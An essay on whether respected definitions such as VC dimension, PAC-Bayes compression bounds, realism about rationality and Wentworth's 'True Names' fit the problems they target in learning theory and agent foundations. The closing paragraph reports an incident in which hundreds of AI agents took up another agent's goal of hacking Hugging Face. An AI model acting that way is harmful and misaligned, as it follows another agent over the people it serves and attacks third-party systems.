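Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the resulting theorem the fundamental result of statistical learning theory. By this theorem, a class guarantees that performance on enough examples is close to performance on new cases, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its capacity (for two labels, its VC dimension) is finite.

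The definition passes all four tests. It brings many kinds of classes under one criterion, and both directions of the proof depend on the defining property. Many researchers in other subjects have used it. Its lemma also had separate origins. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version for their work on probability, published in 1971. In 1972 Norbert Sauer proved it as a result about families of sets, and Saharon Shelah proved it for use in mathematical logic.

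The VC dimension also improves on counting a model's adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but an infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. The number of parameters depends on how someone writes the family down, while the VC dimension depends only on which classifiers the family contains.

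### Random labels and large neural networks

Engineers nevertheless learned little from the theory about large neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained several standard networks on images after replacing the true labels with random ones. The networks easily fitted the random labels but did no better than chance on new images, since random labels contain no pattern to learn. Networks of the same size, trained the same way on the true labels, also fitted their training images and did well on new ones.

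A network that can fit random labels on its whole training set almost certainly has a capacity comparable to the number of examples or larger. At that capacity, the standard bound on the error rate is above 100%, which is too high to be useful.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the classical theory can't be defended by supposing that training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent, so that its effective capacity is low despite its enormous nominal capacity. Networks with low effective capacity would have made many errors on the randomly labelled training examples, but these networks fitted them. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the standard techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, and the networks still did well on new images.

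Noisy data creates a further difficulty. Suppose some labels are mistaken, so that even the best possible classifier is wrong on about 10% of new cases. If a network fits its training examples perfectly, the gap between its error rates on those examples and on new cases is at least about 10 percentage points, however many examples it sees. No theorem can guarantee that this gap will shrink towards zero.

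None of this contradicts the mathematics. The theorem concerns classes that can learn from any source of data, and a class without that guarantee may still do well on the sources people actually use. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had settled which classes have the guarantee, but engineers wanted to know why particular networks did well on photographs, and that result doesn't explain it.

### Wilson's reply

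Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that understanding deep learning never required new ideas about generalisation, because older parts of learning theory already cover it. He concedes that the VC dimension does not explain these results. He relies instead on PAC-Bayes bounds and on simpler "countable hypothesis" bounds, which depend on how much weight a theorist gave the chosen classifier beforehand rather than on the size of the class. If the weight is P, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

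true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples. Any set of weights will do, as long as the theorist fixes them before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1. One choice gives a classifier a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ if it compresses to C bits.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. The maximum gap grows to about 26 points at 10,000 bits and exceeds 100 points above roughly 144,000 bits. Networks with millions of parameters often compress well enough for the bound to be useful. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues showed, with at least 95% confidence, that such a network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, is at most 16.6%.

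The same formula also gives the right result for random labels, which nobody can predict. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so no network that fits them compresses to much less than that, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Wilson also argues that these effects are not unique to neural networks. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve, because that keeps the penalty low, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions without ruling any out.

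His reply largely answers the claim that no existing theory covers the networks, but it leaves part of the original question open. The bound shows that a network will do well on new photographs if it fits the old ones and compresses well, but not why training on photographs produces networks that compress well. Wilson offers some evidence that larger networks are more biased toward compressible solutions, but he says the reason is an open question.

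Sterkenburg and colleagues object more broadly to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. They argue that a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and that people now appeal to the word "simplicity" where they once relied on a theorem. Wilson's bound avoids part of this objection because it is a theorem, and it holds for any language fixed in advance. But since it holds for any such language, it doesn't identify which one will give short descriptions to the networks that training produces. Researchers have to establish that separately, as it depends on the networks and the photographs.

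Both theories are mathematically respectable, so researchers could not have chosen between them on mathematical merit. They could decide which to apply only by calculating the bounds for real networks.

### Whether rationality has a natural definition

Learning from examples has clear cases, but some researchers doubt that rationality has a natural definition. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the mindset that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than biological fitness.

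Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a simple equation, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is like fitness, since human minds and neural networks, their closest copies so far, are both messy. He listed several ideas that seem natural to people with the opposite view, including the idea that evidence fixes a single correct degree of confidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Logical inductors don't require this, because two of them can settle on different prices for a sentence that nobody can prove or refute.

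Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, rejected Ngo's framing. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this mattered little for whether to study it. Biologists built the theory of evolution around fitness, and the theory of kin selection on top of that. If there is a comparable theory of rational agents, people who build such agents should want to know it.

A critic answered that people can build complicated things only on concepts that yield extremely precise predictions. A programmer who writes "x + y" can forget how the machine adds, and large software projects depend on thousands of such concepts. A vaguer concept supports conclusions about closely related matters, but mistakes build up over many steps of reasoning. Demski replied that safety can rest on an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely, as in computer security, where nobody has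 an exact model of every attacker.

Fitness is a more mixed case than Ngo's contrast suggests. Suppose half of a population weighs 10 kilograms and has one offspring each, the other half weighs 12 kilograms and has three each, and offspring weigh the same as their parents. The average weight then rises from 11 kilograms to 11.5 in the next generation. This calculation is as exact as any in physics, but it requires counting the offspring first and doesn't explain why the heavier animals have more. A theory of rationality might also be exact but need measurements it can't supply. Its theorems would then be correct, but much of the work of understanding a particular AI system would remain.

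Ngo has since written that he now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. The participants also disagreed about what the dispute was about, so they have not agreed on what evidence would settle it.

A respected definition can fail to describe a real system. One example is financial markets, which alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Results called coherence theorems imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system, it must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Wentworth looked for a financial market's utility function, then found a theorem that in general a market has none, even if nobody can extract money from it.

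A simpler case shows how this is possible. Two partners own a property together and exchange it only if neither objects. One ranks a house by the sea first, the same house with a leaking roof second, and a flat in the city third. The other ranks the flat first, the sound house second, and the leaking house third. They would exchange the leaking house for the sound one, but never either house for the flat, or the flat for either house. If they were maximising a single utility function, they would have to value the flat as much as each house, and so value the two houses equally, but both partners prefer the sound one. Nobody can exploit them, because every exchange they accept leaves neither partner worse off.

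The coherence theorems are correct, but they assume that a system can rank every pair of options, which these partners can't do. The theorems' good record as mathematics doesn't show whether a given system meets that assumption.

### Wentworth's True Names

Wentworth (2022) is nevertheless optimistic about definitions. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he argues that alignment needs "True Names", mathematical formulations that keep working when somebody optimises hard against them. Most measures fail under such pressure. He tells the story of a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded weight.

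His example of success comes from information theory. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one. An adversary may still learn something. For instance, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but anyone who receives the leaked signal knows whether the internal one is 0. Zero mutual information is a stronger requirement. It holds only when the two signals are statistically independent, so the adversary learns nothing from the leak by any method of analysis.

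One commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero in a physical device, and that it almost never will be. Wentworth answered that bad measures are a problem because they fail in new situations, not because they are slightly inaccurate. If a measure is always within ε of what people really want, the option that scores highest on it is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the measure can overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Similarly, if the mutual information is 0.0002 nats, the leak raises the adversary's chance of guessing the internal signal by at most one percentage point.

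This is a good answer, but it applies only to the channel the engineers had in mind. A device with no radio leak may still reveal its signals through its power consumption. Mutual information is the right measure of what one signal reveals about another, but the definition doesn't identify which signals to consider, so someone still has to list them. Another commenter made a similar point about a theory of how agents could prove that their successors are trustworthy. The theory may be the True Name of something, but it is unclear whether anyone needs agents to prove such things.

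Wentworth expects True Names to turn up in many places, which resembles the tests of unification and rediscovery. But his "acid test" is to show, both mathematically and empirically, that systems satisfying the formulation also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Good theorems meet only the mathematical half of this test.

### Judgement by a small community

Few people work on agent foundations, and those who propose its definitions are often the ones who assess them. This matters more if, as Ngo suggested in 2018, the community tends to select people who already find the field's assumptions plausible, rather than a random sample of qualified mathematicians.

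An example with invented numbers shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose 200 capable people study a definition, and 70% of them find it compelling if it is natural, but only 30% do if it isn't. The number of people convinced, about 140 or about 60, would be excellent evidence of whether the definition is natural. But if only the people it convinces go on to work in the field, a survey of the field will find nearly unanimous approval in both cases. The number of people who left would distinguish the two cases, but it is much harder to find out.

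Insiders and their collaborators have done most of the work on logical inductors and reflective oracles, which is consistent with this worry but does not prove that anyone judged badly.

Levine is trying to bring in more outsiders. His survey addresses mathematicians by field, from logic to geometry, and ends each section with an open problem for people who have never worked on AI safety. The logic section presents logical induction as a way for an agent to have some degree of confidence about what another program will do before the agent finds a proof. If newcomers working on such a problem kept, changed or replaced the definition, their choices would be better evidence of whether it suits the problem than another paper from the original group. The evidence would be better still if the newcomers had arrived with their own problems, since an invitation influences what its readers try first.

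More judges would make assessments of a definition's merit more reliable, but they wouldn't settle whether the definition fits its intended problem. Statisticians, combinatorialists and logicians all found uses for the ideas behind the VC dimension, and they were right about its merit. But the evidence on whether it explains how large neural networks generalize had to come from people who trained them.

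### Keeping a definition and applying it

A reasonable middle position is that mathematical merit justifies keeping a definition and working on it, while its fit to the intended problem needs a separate argument. The VC dimension supports both parts of this position. Researchers were right to keep it, since its theorems remain true and useful where their conditions hold. Its exactness also made the failure informative, because researchers could see from the VC bounds which condition the networks violated, whereas a vague theory of learning could have been made to fit almost any result.

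An argument that a definition fits its target has to refer to that target, as Turing's did. Wilson's bounds can be checked by training a network, measuring its training error, compressing the network and calculating the bound. In Werndl's terms, a definition of this kind needs natural-world-justification, whatever other justifications it has. For a definition of an idealised reasoner, one would have to show which of its assumptions a real system meets, and how the conclusions change when the system meets them only approximately.

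One writer rejected the middle position in 2026, arguing that it makes no sense to ask for more empirical grounding in agent foundations. On this view, if the field can become a self-contained body of concepts and proofs, it needs no experiments, just as building computers does nothing to improve computability theory. If it can't, researchers should study something else. The writer allowed that researchers might test which parts of such a theory are worth pursuing, but counted this as work outside the theory. Anyone who wants to use the theory for alignment still has to do that work, so the disagreement is mostly about where to draw the boundary of the field.

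Altair has a different reason for seeing little use in experiments. In Altair's view, powerful agents don't exist yet, existing models don't show the phenomenon in question, and researchers lack understanding rather than data. A critic replied that humans are generally intelligent and partly act like agents, and that current AI systems are easy to test. If a theory of agency explained nothing about either, it would be hard to see why it should apply to the first powerful systems.

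The critic has the stronger case, and it has become stronger since Altair wrote in August 2025. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking the site Hugging Face, that came from another AI agent and not from a person. These agents may differ greatly from the ones Altair has in mind, but a theory of goals and beliefs should be able to describe them, and researchers can check the theory against transcripts of their reasoning.
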